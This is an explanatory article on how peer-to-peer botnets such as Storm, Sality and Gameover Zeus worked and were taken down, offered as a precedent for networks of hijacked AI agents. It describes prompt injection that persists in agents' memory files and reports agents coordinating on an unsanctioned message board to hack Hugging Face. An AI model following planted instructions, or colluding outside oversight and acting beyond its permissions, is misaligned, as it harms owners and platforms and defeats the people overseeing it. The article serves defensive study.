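# Peer-to-peer botnets and their takedowns as precedents for leaderless networks of hijacked AI agents

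## What is a botnet, and what would make a network of hijacked agents leaderless?

A botnet is a network of computers controlled by someone other than their owners, typically without the owners' knowledge. Each computer is a bot, a machine infected with malware (software that works against the person whose machine it runs on). The person or group in control is the operator. Operators use bots to send spam, steal passwords, swamp websites with traffic or install other criminals' malware for a fee.

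In the most common design, the bots fetch their orders from a command server, a central machine that the operator owns or rents. In peer-to-peer botnets, which criminals took up from about 2006, the bots relay orders to one another, with no central server that they all depend on. Police and security companies found these botnets much harder to break, but over two decades they worked out ways to do it. Their experience is now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as a browser, a shell or email. An attacker can sometimes turn an agent against its owner with a paragraph of text. If hijacked agents formed a network, especially if nobody were running it, peer-to-peer botnets would be the closest precedent defenders have.

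### Why a command server is easy to seize

Every bot has to know where to find the command server, so anyone who captures and studies one bot can find the server too. The server is also a physical machine in some country, usually at a hosting company that wants to avoid trouble with the police. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) described a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices that ran from 200 servers, all in the Netherlands. That is at least 85,000 devices per server. A security researcher reported the network, police seized several of the servers from a hosting provider, and the provider took the botnet offline.

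Operators noticed this weakness long ago, and one of their responses was the domain generation algorithm, a rule that bots use to compute new domain names to try when they lose contact. The rule can use the day's date as its input, so that every bot computes the same names on the same day. The operator, who can compute them too, registers one in advance. Avalanche, a criminal hosting service that authorities disrupted in 2016, provided command servers for 20 strains of malware, and all 20 used such algorithms, according to Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022). The algorithm slows seizure but doesn't prevent it, because investigators who extract the rule from a bot can compute the same names.

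The more radical answer was to drop the central server. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues surveyed the peer-to-peer botnets then active and found that several combined both ideas, and could recover from an attack on their peer-to-peer links by switching to a second channel.

### The parts of a peer-to-peer botnet

Sality is a good worked example, partly because it lasted so long. Researchers first saw the malware in 2003, and a peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with police in several countries, cut Sality's operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines.

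A Sality bot keeps a peer list, which stores the addresses of other bots that it contacts. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the bot checks every 40 minutes whether these peers are still online. Peers that answer gain reputation, and the bot eventually drops those that repeatedly fail to answer. Bots also ask their peers for newer instructions than the ones they have, so a new instruction spreads through the network without any machine having to reach all the others.

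Most computers, however, cannot take part on equal terms. A firewall typically blocks incoming connections that no computer behind it requested. Address translation, which lets all the devices in a home or office share one public internet address, has much the same effect, because outside computers cannot start a connection to those devices, though the devices can still connect out. In the botnets that Rossow and colleagues measured, 60 to 87 percent of the machines they enumerated were behind a firewall, address translation or a similar barrier. These machines depend on super peers, the bots that are reachable from the public internet, and Sality's peer lists held only super peers.

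The barrier also hides most of a botnet from anyone who tries to count it. On one day in November 2012 a crawler, a program that asks each bot for its peers and then asks those peers in turn, got answers from 8,244 addresses in the larger of Sality's two networks. A listening machine that the same researchers had planted in the network, and which simply waited for bots to call, logged 912,090. (Addresses are an imperfect proxy for machines, because a home connection may change its address during the day, but that cannot explain a hundredfold gap.)

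Rossow and colleagues model a botnet as a directed graph *G = (V, E)*, which is useful mainly because it makes clear what a defender has to achieve. The nodes *V* are the bots, divided into those that others can contact, those that can only make outgoing connections, and those that are offline but still on another bot's peer list. An edge *(u, v)* means that bot *u* has bot *v* on its peer list. Defenders can change the network's structure only by removing entries from peer lists, which deletes edges, or by adding entries, which inserts edges.

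Defenders' main tool is the sinkhole, a machine they run that bots contact in place of the operator's network. According to Shadowserver, a nonprofit that runs many sinkholes, defenders usually build one by taking over a domain name that the malware relies on. A peer-to-peer botnet may have no such name, so defenders instead poison the bots' peer lists by replacing genuine entries with useless addresses or the addresses of sinkholes. In the graph model, the poisoning is complete when every live bot has at least one sinkhole on its list and can reach no peers except sinkholes. The network is then centralised around machines the defenders control.

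A defender inside a peer-to-peer botnet can pass messages along and answer queries, but usually cannot order the bots to delete themselves, because the bots accept only orders with the operator's digital signature. The operator signs each order with a secret key, and every bot carries a matching public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one. Nugache, one of the earliest peer-to-peer botnets, signed its commands this way, and Sality's bots checked the signatures on the programs they received.

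A signature lets a bot verify an order, but not the machine that delivered it. Rossow and colleagues argue that this gap is inherent, because securely checking every member's identity would require a central trusted authority, which is incompatible with a self-organising network. In Sality, any publicly reachable machine that gave the right replies counted as a peer, and CrowdStrike used this weakness.

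### Cutting off the operator and cleaning up the victims

A takedown here means an operation that cuts an operator off from a botnet, while clean-up means removing the malware from victims' systems. Success at one implies little about the other, though news coverage tends to conflate them. For example, switching off 200 servers in the Netherlands does not remove the malware from 17 million devices.

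The action against Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into their victims' networks, shows the difference between a takedown and a clean-up. US authorities took Gootloader down by seizing the domain names that criminals used to deliver and control it. Separately, with a court's permission, they cleaned up more than 100 servers by removing the malware from them. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) puts the number of computers infected since 2018 at 25,000 or more, so the direct removal reached a small part of the damage. Shadowserver also helped internet providers and national response teams to find infected systems and warn their owners.

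The work on Sality was divided in the same way. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes notifying victims and repairing their machines as a task that ran alongside the sinkhole operation. CrowdStrike says this task matters because the malware already on the bots is still active, even though they can receive nothing new. Sality copies itself into other program files and spreads over shared folders and removable drives without its operator's help, so losing the operator does not by itself stop the spread.

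Takedowns often outpace clean-up because cutting bots off from their operator can neutralise thousands at once, without anyone touching a victim's computer. Cleaning them means getting into each machine or persuading its owner, who may never have heard of the botnet, to act. Machines infected through Avalanche were still contacting sinkholes in 2022, more than five years after its disruption.

### How an attacker hijacks an agent

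An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its task, chooses an action such as opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done. Many agents access a model over the internet through the company that runs it, called the model provider. Others use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider.

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, which the agent then follows as an instruction. A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that someone has caused, by prompt injection or other means, to pursue a goal its owner did not set. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is command and which is data. A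 language model offers no such separation, because it receives the owner's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes prompt injection may never be completely fixed, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists current remedies, including detecting suspicious text and training models to give priority to real instructions. It observes that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two." It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real powers that an outsider can persuade it to misuse.

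A malicious instruction can outlast the conversation that brought it in if the agent saves it to a file it will read again. Agents write to memory files, to files that describe their own role, and to lists of chores that they reread on a schedule. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a security researcher's demonstration from March 2026, took over three agent programs this way, one through a document, one through an email and one through a web page. The planted text then kept each of them checking in for new tasks.

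The results were less consistent than that suggests. One agent spotted the planted instruction later, while summarising its notes for the day. Another followed it for a time and then ignored it, and some carried out only part of it. A hijacked agent may behave differently from one day to the next, unlike a Sality bot, which ran the same protocol for most of two decades. That is awkward for an attacker, but it is also awkward for a defender because an agent that seems to have stopped obeying may still have the instruction on file.

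The researcher installed no malware in the ordinary sense, so there may be no malicious program for a virus scanner to find. Cleaning up instead means removing a few sentences from a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Embrace The Red recommends watching such files for unexpected changes, logging what agents read and why they acted, and having a way to shut an agent down at once and replace its passwords and keys.

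### Three meanings of "leaderless"

"Leaderless" can mean that a network has no central server, no outside operator controlling it, or no coordinator (a member that assigns work to the other members). These claims are easy to confuse, but in real cases one has been true of a network while another was false.

Sality's network of thousands of computers had no central server and maintained itself, but an operator still decided what the bots did. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the network received a program for flooding a web forum where people were following the attack on Kharkiv. In September 2023 it received another, aimed at a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, which the operator had compiled seconds before uploading it. CrowdStrike suspects a personal grudge.

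An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had the opposite arrangement. A large group of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without an outside operator giving the orders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used the board, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the same investigation. The agents had no operator, but they did have a common meeting place that defenders could close.

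Agent Commander had a central server and an operator but no coordinator. Each hijacked agent fetched its tasks, written in ordinary language, from the researcher's server, and none took tasks from another agent.

Peer-to-peer botnets, including the two best known, Storm and Gameover Zeus, were leaderless only in the sense that their bots did not all depend on a central server. Someone outside the network decided what the bots were used for. It hardly makes sense to ask whether the bots had a coordinator, because bots that relay signed orders have no decisions to divide among themselves.

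A central server, a coordinator and an operator each give defenders a different target. Defenders have no single machine to seize if there is no central server, and no member whose removal would leave the rest idle if there is no coordinator. A missing operator is the most awkward case, because a takedown consists of cutting the operator off, and here there would be nobody to cut off or arrest. Defenders could still break the links between the agents, but each agent might carry on alone, following the instructions in its files, so defenders would have to rely much more on clean-up.

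Two questions follow. Could hijacked agents coordinate with no one directing them? And which of the methods that worked against botnets would clear them?

The botnet record is mostly useful for the second question. It covers about twenty years of attempts to dismantle networks that ran on other people's machines, mostly without the owners' knowledge, and whose members accepted messages from strangers. Hijacked agents could share all of those features. The record is much less useful for the first question, because a peer-to-peer botnet can keep running and spreading after its operator has gone, but its bots only carry out orders and cannot set themselves new ones. The record does show that operators chose targets, supplied new programs, signed orders and collected the money. Agents with nobody behind them would have to divide that work among themselves or do without it.

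## How did Storm and Gameover Zeus work without a central server?

Storm and Gameover Zeus both had servers, but neither relied on a fixed server whose address every bot carried and anyone who captured a bot could find. Their peer-to-peer networks kept bots in touch with the operator's machines, which the operator could replace if somebody shut them down. Storm's bots looked up addresses in a shared directory, while Gameover Zeus's bots passed information to their neighbours.

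### The directory that Storm borrowed

Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, date the first Storm email they know of to 29 December 2006. It contained New Year wishes and a copy of the malware. Storm's name comes from emails sent the following month, when a windstorm called Kyrill was in the news.

Each copy of Storm came with an initial list of peers, which it used to join the file-sharing network Overnet. Many people still used Overnet, although its main program, eDonkey2000, had officially shut down in early 2006. Storm's traffic therefore mixed with that of people sharing music and films.

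Overnet kept its information in a distributed hash table, a directory divided among all the members so that each holds a small part. *Storm*, by Enright, Voelker and colleagues, explains the idea with a line of people who have each picked a random number. Someone leaving a note puts it in a numbered envelope and gives copies to the people whose numbers are closest to the envelope's. Someone who wants the note asks anyone in the line for people they know with numbers closer to the envelope's, asks those people the same thing, and stops when nobody can name anyone closer. The writer and the reader never have to meet, and it doesn't much matter if a few people leave the line.

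In Overnet, the people are computers, the numbers run from 0 to 2^128 − 1, and the number on the envelope is the key. Overnet measures closeness using XOR, written *d(a, b) = a ⊕ b*, following the design that Maymounkov and Mazières set out in *Kademlia*. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, and the distance is the result read as a binary number.

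Suppose identifiers had only four bits and a bot were searching for key 1011. Peer 1001 differs from the key only in the third bit, so the XOR is 0010 and the distance is 2. For peer 1110 the XOR is 0101, or 5, and for 0111 it is 1100, or 12, so the search moves towards 1001. Subtraction would have put the three peers at similar distances of 2, 3 and 4. XOR puts 0111 much further away because it differs from the key in the first bit, which is worth 8.

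Searches stay short because a peer that shares more of the key's opening bits is always closer to the key than one that shares fewer, so each step can aim to match at least one more bit. Each computer keeps many contacts near its own number and only a few far away, but those few are enough to send a search in the right direction. If every step halves the number of remaining peers, a search among 30,000 bots takes about 15 steps.

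Storm's bots queried three peers at each step in case some had gone offline. For the same reason, a computer publishing an entry stored copies on twenty peers and renewed them regularly.

### Keys computed from the date

Storm's bots and operators had to arrive at the same key without communicating first. They combined the day's date with a whole number from 0 to 31, which gave 32 possible keys a day. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that each bot used only one of each day's 32 keys, but worked with the keys for yesterday, today and tomorrow at once so that bots in different time zones stayed synchronized. Each bot also set its clock from a public time server.

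This is close to a domain generation algorithm, with places in a directory instead of domain names. The operators didn't have to register domains, and no registrar could suspend a place in Overnet. But as with generated domains, defenders could predict the keys too. Holz and colleagues ran Storm repeatedly on a test machine and logged its searches, which gave them all 32 keys each day. By setting the machine's clock forward, they could collect a future day's keys without working out the formula.

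The information stored at those keys changed over time. In early 2007 the operators published web addresses from which bots downloaded new components, such as the ability to send spam. They redesigned the system within a few months. By May 2008, in the version that Enright and colleagues describe, the peer-to-peer network carried no orders, and bots used it only to find a proxy, a fellow bot that would connect them to the operators' servers.

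A newly infected computer tested whether machines elsewhere on the internet could reach it. If they could, it advertised itself as a possible proxy, under keys that only the operators searched. The operators' machines found these advertisements and activated the candidates with an encrypted packet. An activated proxy was a super peer appointed by the operators. It then advertised its services under a separate set of 32 daily keys, where the other bots looked for it.

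Computers that outsiders could not reach became workers, which mostly sent spam. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, in *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, ran 16 Storm bots in virtual machines over the winter of 2007–08 and watched their traffic. A worker received its first instructions an average of about four minutes after starting up. It got message templates, wording to vary them and a list of roughly 1,000 addresses, and it sent some 152 messages a minute. It then reported which messages had got through (about one in six), so that the operators could prune their lists. Proxies relayed the instructions and reports between the workers and a very small number of master servers at "bullet-proof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints.

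In October 2007 the operators took Storm off Overnet by scrambling every message with a 40-byte key. The protocol was otherwise unchanged, but ordinary file-sharing programs could no longer take part. The move made some extra work for researchers, but it also made the bots easier to count. On Overnet, Holz and colleagues had found between 45,000 and 80,000 peers online at a time, but could prove that Storm was on only 5,000 to 6,000 a day. On the private network they could treat every peer as a bot, and they counted between 5,000 and 40,000 online at once from December 2007 to February 2008.

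Some of the peers in Storm's network were researchers, since anyone who understood the protocol could join. So many groups did that Enright and colleagues needed a way to tell real bots from impostors. They used a flaw in Storm's random-number generator, which gave real bots identifiers that followed a recognisable pattern. At a security conference in 2008, people joked that researchers would eventually outnumber the bots.

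### A Gameover Zeus bot from infection to theft

Zeus began in 2006 as a kit that criminals bought to build their own botnets, mainly for stealing banking passwords. Its source code leaked in May 2011, and by that autumn one group was running a peer-to-peer version, later known as Gameover Zeus, which lasted until 2014. In March 2012 Microsoft won a court order to seize 147 domains and several servers that Zeus and related botnets used, but the peer-to-peer version was unaffected.

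Stone-Gross (2012), in *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS*, traced the attack from the first email to the stolen money. A typical victim received what looked like an unpaid bill or an order confirmation. The group sent these emails through Cutwail, a large spam botnet for hire, rather than from their own bots. A link in the message led through a hacked website to a page that tried a series of known flaws in the victim's browser and its plug-ins. If one worked, the page installed a small program called Pony, which stole saved passwords and then downloaded Gameover Zeus from another hacked site. Two of 41 antivirus products flagged a sample of the malware that Stone-Gross submitted in July 2012.

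The new bot computed an identifier from the computer's name and a label on its hard disk. It then contacted the peers on a list built into the program and asked them for the addresses of others. Each reply held up to 10 addresses, and a bot could store 150. From then on it contacted its neighbours every 30 minutes to check that they were still there.

Gameover Zeus also used XOR distance, but only to choose which addresses a bot shared. When a bot received a request for peers, it replied with the entries on its list that were closest to an identifier in the request. Gameover Zeus did not store information at particular places in the network, so a bot had nothing to look up.

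Bots checked which versions of the program and configuration file their neighbours had, and downloaded newer ones from them. The configuration file listed the websites to attack and what to do on each. When a victim visited one, the malware could insert a form into the real page with fields for a card number, PIN or mother's maiden name. The form was hard to spot because the browser still showed the right address. The operators could change the form by releasing a new configuration file.

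The victim's bot encrypted the answers and sent them to a proxy bot, which passed them on towards a server where the operators collected stolen data. The operators changed the proxies frequently and announced the new ones through the network, with each bot telling its neighbours. They signed these announcements, as they signed the program and the configuration file, so an outsider could not declare their own machine a proxy and collect the passwords. But Rossow and colleagues found that the signed commands contained nothing to show whether they had been used before, so someone could record an old one and send it again.

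A bot that could not update its program or its configuration for seven days tried a set of built-in addresses. If those failed, it used a domain generation algorithm to produce domain names and tried them until one supplied a fresh list of peers. Stone-Gross reported 1,000 names a day, but the later study by Rossow and colleagues reported 1,000 a week. The weekly figure is probably more accurate, since Stone-Gross was also an author of that study.

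Estimates of Gameover Zeus's size differ partly because they cover different periods. Between 25 April and 11 July 2012, Stone-Gross collected 678,205 bot identifiers from peer lists, although the crawler could connect to only 14.7 percent of them. In November, Rossow and colleagues logged about 140,000 identifiers in a day. The population turned over quickly, with up to 25,000 new infections in a single day, so a count over eleven weeks would be much higher than a one-day count.

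### Shared directories and gossip

Researchers call a network like Storm's structured because the protocol determines where each piece of information belongs. Gameover Zeus was unstructured, and its bots spread information by gossip, each exchanging it with whichever peers it knew.

A structured network suits an operator who wants to leave a message and disappear. Storm's proxies had to publish their addresses to only a few peers, and any bot could find them in a few steps without every other bot having to store or forward them. But a defender who knows the day's keys also knows where the bots will look. Storm had 32 such keys for its proxies each day, and Overnet let anybody publish anything under them. Holz and colleagues showed in tests that they could drown out Storm's entries with their own.

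A botnet that spreads commands by gossip has no single place where a defender can block them. The operator can give a new configuration to a few bots, which pass it on to others, and if a defender blocks one route, it will probably arrive by another. But each bot's neighbours are home and office computers that people switch off, so the bot has to keep accepting new addresses from unknown machines. This makes the peer list the weak point, which is why peer-list poisoning became the usual method against unstructured botnets.

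Operators seem to have preferred gossip to structured networks. Storm was the only structured network among the eight botnet families that Rossow and colleagues compared, and all the recent ones relied on gossip. Even Waledac, which appeared in December 2008 and which researchers consider Storm's successor, dropped the hash table. This may be because of what researchers had done to Storm, though gossip is also simpler to program. Most academic work was still about structured botnets in 2013.

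### How well the active botnets resisted mapping and disruption

*SoK: P2PWNED*, a survey by Rossow and colleagues, tested these differences on live networks. Eleven peer-to-peer botnets were active in November 2012, from four families: Gameover Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess (which downloaded other malware onto its victims' computers) and Kelihos (which mainly sent spam).

The researchers crawled all eleven networks for 24 hours. In seven, they also ran sensors, which are listening machines like the one that exposed Sality's hidden population. They had planted these three weeks earlier so that the sensors' addresses had time to spread among the bots. The researchers then built and tested prototype sinkhole attacks. The table gives one network from each family.

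| Botnet | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses the sensor logged | Peer-list entries replaceable in one exchange | Fallback if the peer-to-peer network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, larger network | 8,244 | 912,090 | 1 | None |
| Gameover Zeus | 8,306 | 193,495 | 10 | Domain generation algorithm |
| ZeroAccess, largest network | 88,804 | 443,039 | 16 | None |
| Kelihos, third version | 1,877 | Not measured | All | A domain name pointing to other bots |

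The gap between the two counts varied from about fivefold in ZeroAccess to more than a hundredfold in Sality. Much of this variation came from differences in the bots' peer lists. Sality's bots stored only super peers and named one of them in each reply, so a crawler collected few addresses. ZeroAccess's bots stored any address they received, reachable or not, so the crawler collected hundreds of thousands of addresses that never answered it.

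Some of those addresses were invalid, and a crawler cannot check a computer behind a firewall. A sensor often can, because when such a computer contacts it, the sensor can send a query back over that connection. In the newer version of ZeroAccess, 98 percent of the computers that contacted the sensor replied to the query as a bot should. This check helps with clean-up because internet providers use these lists to warn customers, and warning someone without the malware wastes time.

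Counting addresses also overstates the number of bots. Gameover Zeus gave each machine a lasting identifier, so the researchers could tell that 19 percent of machines appeared at more than one address within 24 hours. The 193,495 addresses in the table therefore correspond to only about 140,000 bots.

Of the four families, Kelihos and ZeroAccess were much easier to disrupt than Gameover Zeus and Sality. Kelihos was the weakest, because a single message could replace a bot's whole peer list and the false entries then spread by themselves. Researchers had already sinkholed two earlier versions of it, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a new version followed each time. Defenders could also attack ZeroAccess, but its bots refreshed their peer lists so quickly that defenders would have to keep sending false entries. Gameover Zeus's bots blocked any address that contacted them too often, and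 a defender who isolated them would have about a week before they turned to the fallback domains. Sality had no fallback, but its bots would not drop a peer that had answered reliably.

These verdicts are partly predictions. The team isolated bots one at a time and did not try to bring down a network, partly because defenders would find it almost impossible to reach a botnet again once it had broken into fragments. Bots behind firewalls stayed isolated, but super peers soon recovered because other bots still had their addresses and contacted them again. The prediction for Sality has been fairly accurate. CrowdStrike cut off its operator only nearly 14 years later, when the botnet was far smaller.

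A botnet's lifespan was also a poor guide to its strength. ZeroAccess was one of the easier families in the survey to sinkhole, yet it was among the longest-lived, presumably because nobody with the means had yet made a serious attempt.

### Where central control survived

Whoever held the private signing key controlled Gameover Zeus. All the other botnets active in November 2012 also signed their commands. Signatures keep defenders from giving orders, but anyone who obtains the operator's key can command every bot. Rossow and colleagues point out that police who seized the machines on which an operator prepares commands might be able to order the bots to remove themselves.

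Storm's commands carried no signatures, and in 2008 researchers demonstrated that anyone could make its bots download and run a program. Its operators kept control more laboriously, by running the master servers, appointing the proxies and changing the network's architecture more than once in response to researchers. The bots could find a new proxy by themselves, but they could not have redesigned the protocol.

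Five of the eight peer-to-peer botnet families in the survey, including Storm and Gameover Zeus, also used central servers, for instance to collect stolen data. Seizing those servers usually achieved little, because the operator could use the peer-to-peer network to point the bots to new ones. This still required someone to rent the replacements. Sality, Nugache and ZeroAccess relied on their peer-to-peer networks alone, but their orders still came from an operator.

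The plainest evidence of an owner is the money. To find out what Storm's spam earned, Kanich and colleagues ran eight of its proxies themselves and altered the instructions passing through, so that links in the spam led to a copy of the operators' online pharmacy that took no payments. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in all. The researchers reckoned that they were handling about 1.5 percent of Storm's workers, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign at roughly $7,000 a day. (A figure scaled up from 28 customers is very rough, as they readily admit.)

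They also made a good argument that the people running Storm were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, not for a client, and probably earned a commission on each sale. Criminals who rented out botnets charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a client would have spent more than $25,000 on this mailing, about nine times what it brought in. The pharmacy spam also went to almost exactly the same mix of email domains as the spam that spread Storm itself, which only its operators had a reason to send.

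Gameover Zeus's operators took money directly from bank accounts, so they also needed money mules, accomplices who receive a stolen transfer, keep a commission and wire on the rest. A mule usually had to live in the same country as the victim to avoid arousing suspicion. Cutwail sent fake job offers for home-based "financial administrators" in English, German and Italian. Stone-Gross believes that some of these were for the Gameover Zeus group, though it is difficult to tie a mailing to a particular botnet.

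From about November 2011, the group also flooded banks' websites with traffic when they made a large transfer, so that customers could not log in and notice the theft. They used a separate commercial kit that sold for $200 to $1,200. The flood generally lasted a few hours for a wire transfer, but could last days for the slower kind of bank payment. The peer-to-peer network delivered the passwords, but people still had to recruit the mules and decide when to move the money.

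## How were peer-to-peer botnets taken from their operators?

Defenders took over peer-to-peer botnets mostly by joining them. The bots communicated with any machine that followed their protocol, so researchers could pose as bots, cut the real bots' links to each other and leave them connected only to a sinkhole. This worked if the operator had no other way to reach the bots. The operators of Gameover Zeus had several other ways, and defenders failed twice before closing them all at once.

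### From a captured bot to a sinkhole

To take over a peer-to-peer botnet, researchers first have to reconstruct the bots' protocol from a copy of the malware. *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* (Andriesse, 2018) describes how researchers did this for Gameover Zeus. The malware was encrypted and unpacked itself only when it ran, so they ran it in a virtual machine and copied the unpacked program from memory. This gave them 268,800 lines of low-level code with no meaningful names. They searched it for the instructions that send data over a network, found the routine that scrambled each outgoing message, and reversed it. They then worked out the message format by comparing the unscrambled messages. For example, each request shared a run of 20 bytes with its reply, which probably served to match the two.

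Most botnets encrypt their messages, but the encryption gives little protection because every bot has to carry whatever it needs to read them. Rossow and colleagues found that reverse-engineering could recover the keys and methods in every case they studied. Since the bots in a network run much the same program, a weakness that researchers find in one copy usually exists on thousands of machines.

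The next step is to map the network with crawlers and sensors. There is no command server to attack, so a takedown depends on an accurate picture of the infected population, as Andriesse, Rossow and Bos argue in *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*. A sensor is a false peer, and false peers are easy to create in large numbers. Holz and colleagues introduced 2^24 of them, almost 17 million, into the networks that Storm used.

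A false peer has no influence until real bots add it to their peer lists, and the way to get it added differs by protocol. A Gameover Zeus bot with fewer than 50 peers on its list added any machine that sent it a request. It also updated a peer's address when that peer's identifier appeared at a new one, which is reasonable because home computers' addresses change. Researchers could therefore contact a bot using the identifier of one of its peers, and the bot would replace that peer's address with the researchers' own.

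Poisoning takes time, and the last few genuine entries matter a great deal. In an invented example, a bot has 100 genuine entries and checks its list every 40 minutes, and defenders replace a fifth of the remaining genuine entries in each cycle. After *n* cycles, 100 × 0.8^*n* are left, which is about 11 after 10 cycles (6 hours and 40 minutes) and about 1 after 20 cycles (a little over 13 hours).

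A bot needs only one working peer to receive a new instruction or a fresh set of addresses, so a single genuine entry among 100 can keep it connected. If each entry independently has a one-in-five chance of being replaced per cycle, the chance that all 100 are replaced within 20 cycles is (1 − 0.8^20)^100, or about 31 percent. More than two thirds of the bots would still have a link to the network after 20 cycles, but only about 1 percent would after 40.

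Real bots also learn new addresses during the poisoning. If other bots restored two genuine entries to the list in every cycle, the average number of genuine entries would never fall below 10, because at that level the fifth removed in each cycle is also two. Defenders therefore do better to poison the whole network at once than one bot at a time.

Defenders could isolate the bots by cutting the links between them. Rossow and colleagues prefer to redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a machine the defenders control, which keeps the bots within reach and records which machines are infected. But thousands of bots then contact the same few sinkholes, so the operator can easily spot and attack them. Defenders also have to keep the bots from using any fallback channel. They faced both problems with Gameover Zeus.

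### Drowning out Storm's directory

Storm needed a different approach because its bots found their proxies by looking up keys in a shared directory. Holz and colleagues tried two ways of interfering with those lookups.

One was an eclipse attack, in which the researchers placed false peers closer to a key than any real peer. Anyone publishing or searching under that key should have reached the false peers, and similar experiments had worked on Kad, another file-sharing network. The attack failed here because peers stored entries all over the network, not just close to the key, so the researchers could not surround the entries.

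The other was a pollution attack, which did work. The researchers published large numbers of fake entries under a key that Storm was using. In each round, which took about five seconds, they tried to place the fakes on about 2,200 peers whose identifiers began with the same four bits as the key, and about 400 accepted them. A bot searching for the key then received so many results that it stopped looking before it reached the genuine ones. Within minutes, Storm's entries had almost disappeared from ordinary searches.

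They came back when the researchers stopped. Storm's bots kept publishing, so defenders would have had to publish fakes for as long as the botnet existed. They would also have had to cover a lot of keys. Each version of Storm used 32 a day, but the researchers saw Storm entries under roughly 1,000 keys a day, which suggests that many versions were in circulation. Holz and colleagues concluded that polluting all the keys they had identified would disrupt the botnet, though the measurements they published are for one key. Even during the attack, a search that asked every peer in the network still found the genuine entries. (Rossow and colleagues later credited the eclipse attack with cutting off the bots, but the original paper is clear that it was pollution.)

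Cutting off Storm would also have meant isolating a large number of bots. After a wave of new infections over Christmas, its private network settled at 15,000 to 30,000 bots online in January 2008.

### Why the early attacks on Gameover Zeus failed

Researchers from universities and security companies first attacked Gameover Zeus on 27 April 2012. They replaced the entries in bots' peer lists with sinkhole addresses, and a monitor run by Poland's computer emergency team recorded a sharp fall in the number of bots contacting it.

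*Neutralizing Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Andriesse, 2013) reports that the operators responded on 10 May by flooding the sinkholes with traffic and sending the bots an update that blocked several ranges of internet addresses. The poisoning held wherever it was complete, but it was incomplete on most bots, so the researchers kept contact with only about 20 percent of them. The bots they kept included machines behind firewalls or address translation whose peer lists contained only sinkholes. Those machines had no genuine peer left to send them the update, and no outsider could contact them to restore one.

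The researchers also did not know about the proxy layer during the first attack, according to one of the people who later planned Operation Tovar (Krebs on Security, 2014). Bots that had lost all their peers could still reach the operators' servers through the proxies.

The researchers' second attack made the poisoning harder to notice. They kept most of the addresses on a bot's list but changed the port numbers, which tell a computer which program a message is meant for. Messages to those peers then failed to reach them, and the bot removed those peers from its list after a few checks. In one example, a list of ten peers shrank to two after three rounds, and both were sinkholes. The method also needed fewer sinkholes and put less load on them.

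The researchers needed another method to reach bots behind firewalls. A Gameover Zeus bot contacted each new address before adding it to its peer list, which briefly opened a path through the firewall. The researchers gave the bots the addresses of helper machines, which were set up to fail this check but keep the path open. The researchers could then send false entries back through that path.

About 97 percent of the bots ended up in the sinkholes, but the attack still failed because infected computers could send stolen passwords through the proxies and receive commands from them. The fallback domains also remained. A bot tried these domains if its peer list stopped changing, so the researchers rotated some of the false entries every 30 minutes. This could only delay the fallback, since a bot that had received no update for seven days would try the domains anyway.

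The operators responded by making bots block any address that contacted them too often. The researchers could then make a bot block a genuine peer by forging repeated messages from it. A planner told Krebs on Security that the operators had "clearly overreacted" to earlier attacks and added features that defenders could exploit. Blocking was probably one of those features.

### Operation Tovar

In Operation Tovar, on 30 May 2014, the FBI, police in other countries, security companies and university researchers moved against every part of Gameover Zeus at the same time. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes how the botnet's parts fitted together.

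The researchers again poisoned the peer lists, which stopped the bots from passing updates to one another. This time they also targeted each bot's ranked list of up to 20 proxies. Although the operators signed their announcements of new proxies, researchers could poison these lists in much the same way as peer lists. But a bot changed proxy only when its current one, or the server behind it, stopped responding, so the researchers needed internet providers to cut off the real proxies.

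The defenders had also reprogrammed the domain generation algorithm, so they knew in advance which names the bots might try. The organisations that run the relevant domain endings pointed these names at a server the defenders controlled. That server gave any bot that fell back on the domains a new peer list, which led it back to the defenders. One of the planners told Krebs on Security that by then bots were consulting the domains about twice a week even when nothing was wrong, so poisoning the peer lists alone would have been pointless.

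Some of the domain organisations helped voluntarily, but others required a court order. The US authorities obtained a temporary restraining order in a civil case. It required the defendants to stop and the domain organisations to redirect the bots' traffic, and it authorised the substitute server. Names ending in .ru needed more than this, so the court also ordered internet providers to block connections to them. One of the planners said that personal contacts helped too, because the people who run the domain name system tend to know each other.

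The order also covered CryptoLocker, ransomware that Gameover Zeus installed on some of its victims' computers. CryptoLocker had its own algorithm for generating the domain names it used to reach a server and get an encryption key. Taking over those domains kept it from locking files on newly infected machines.

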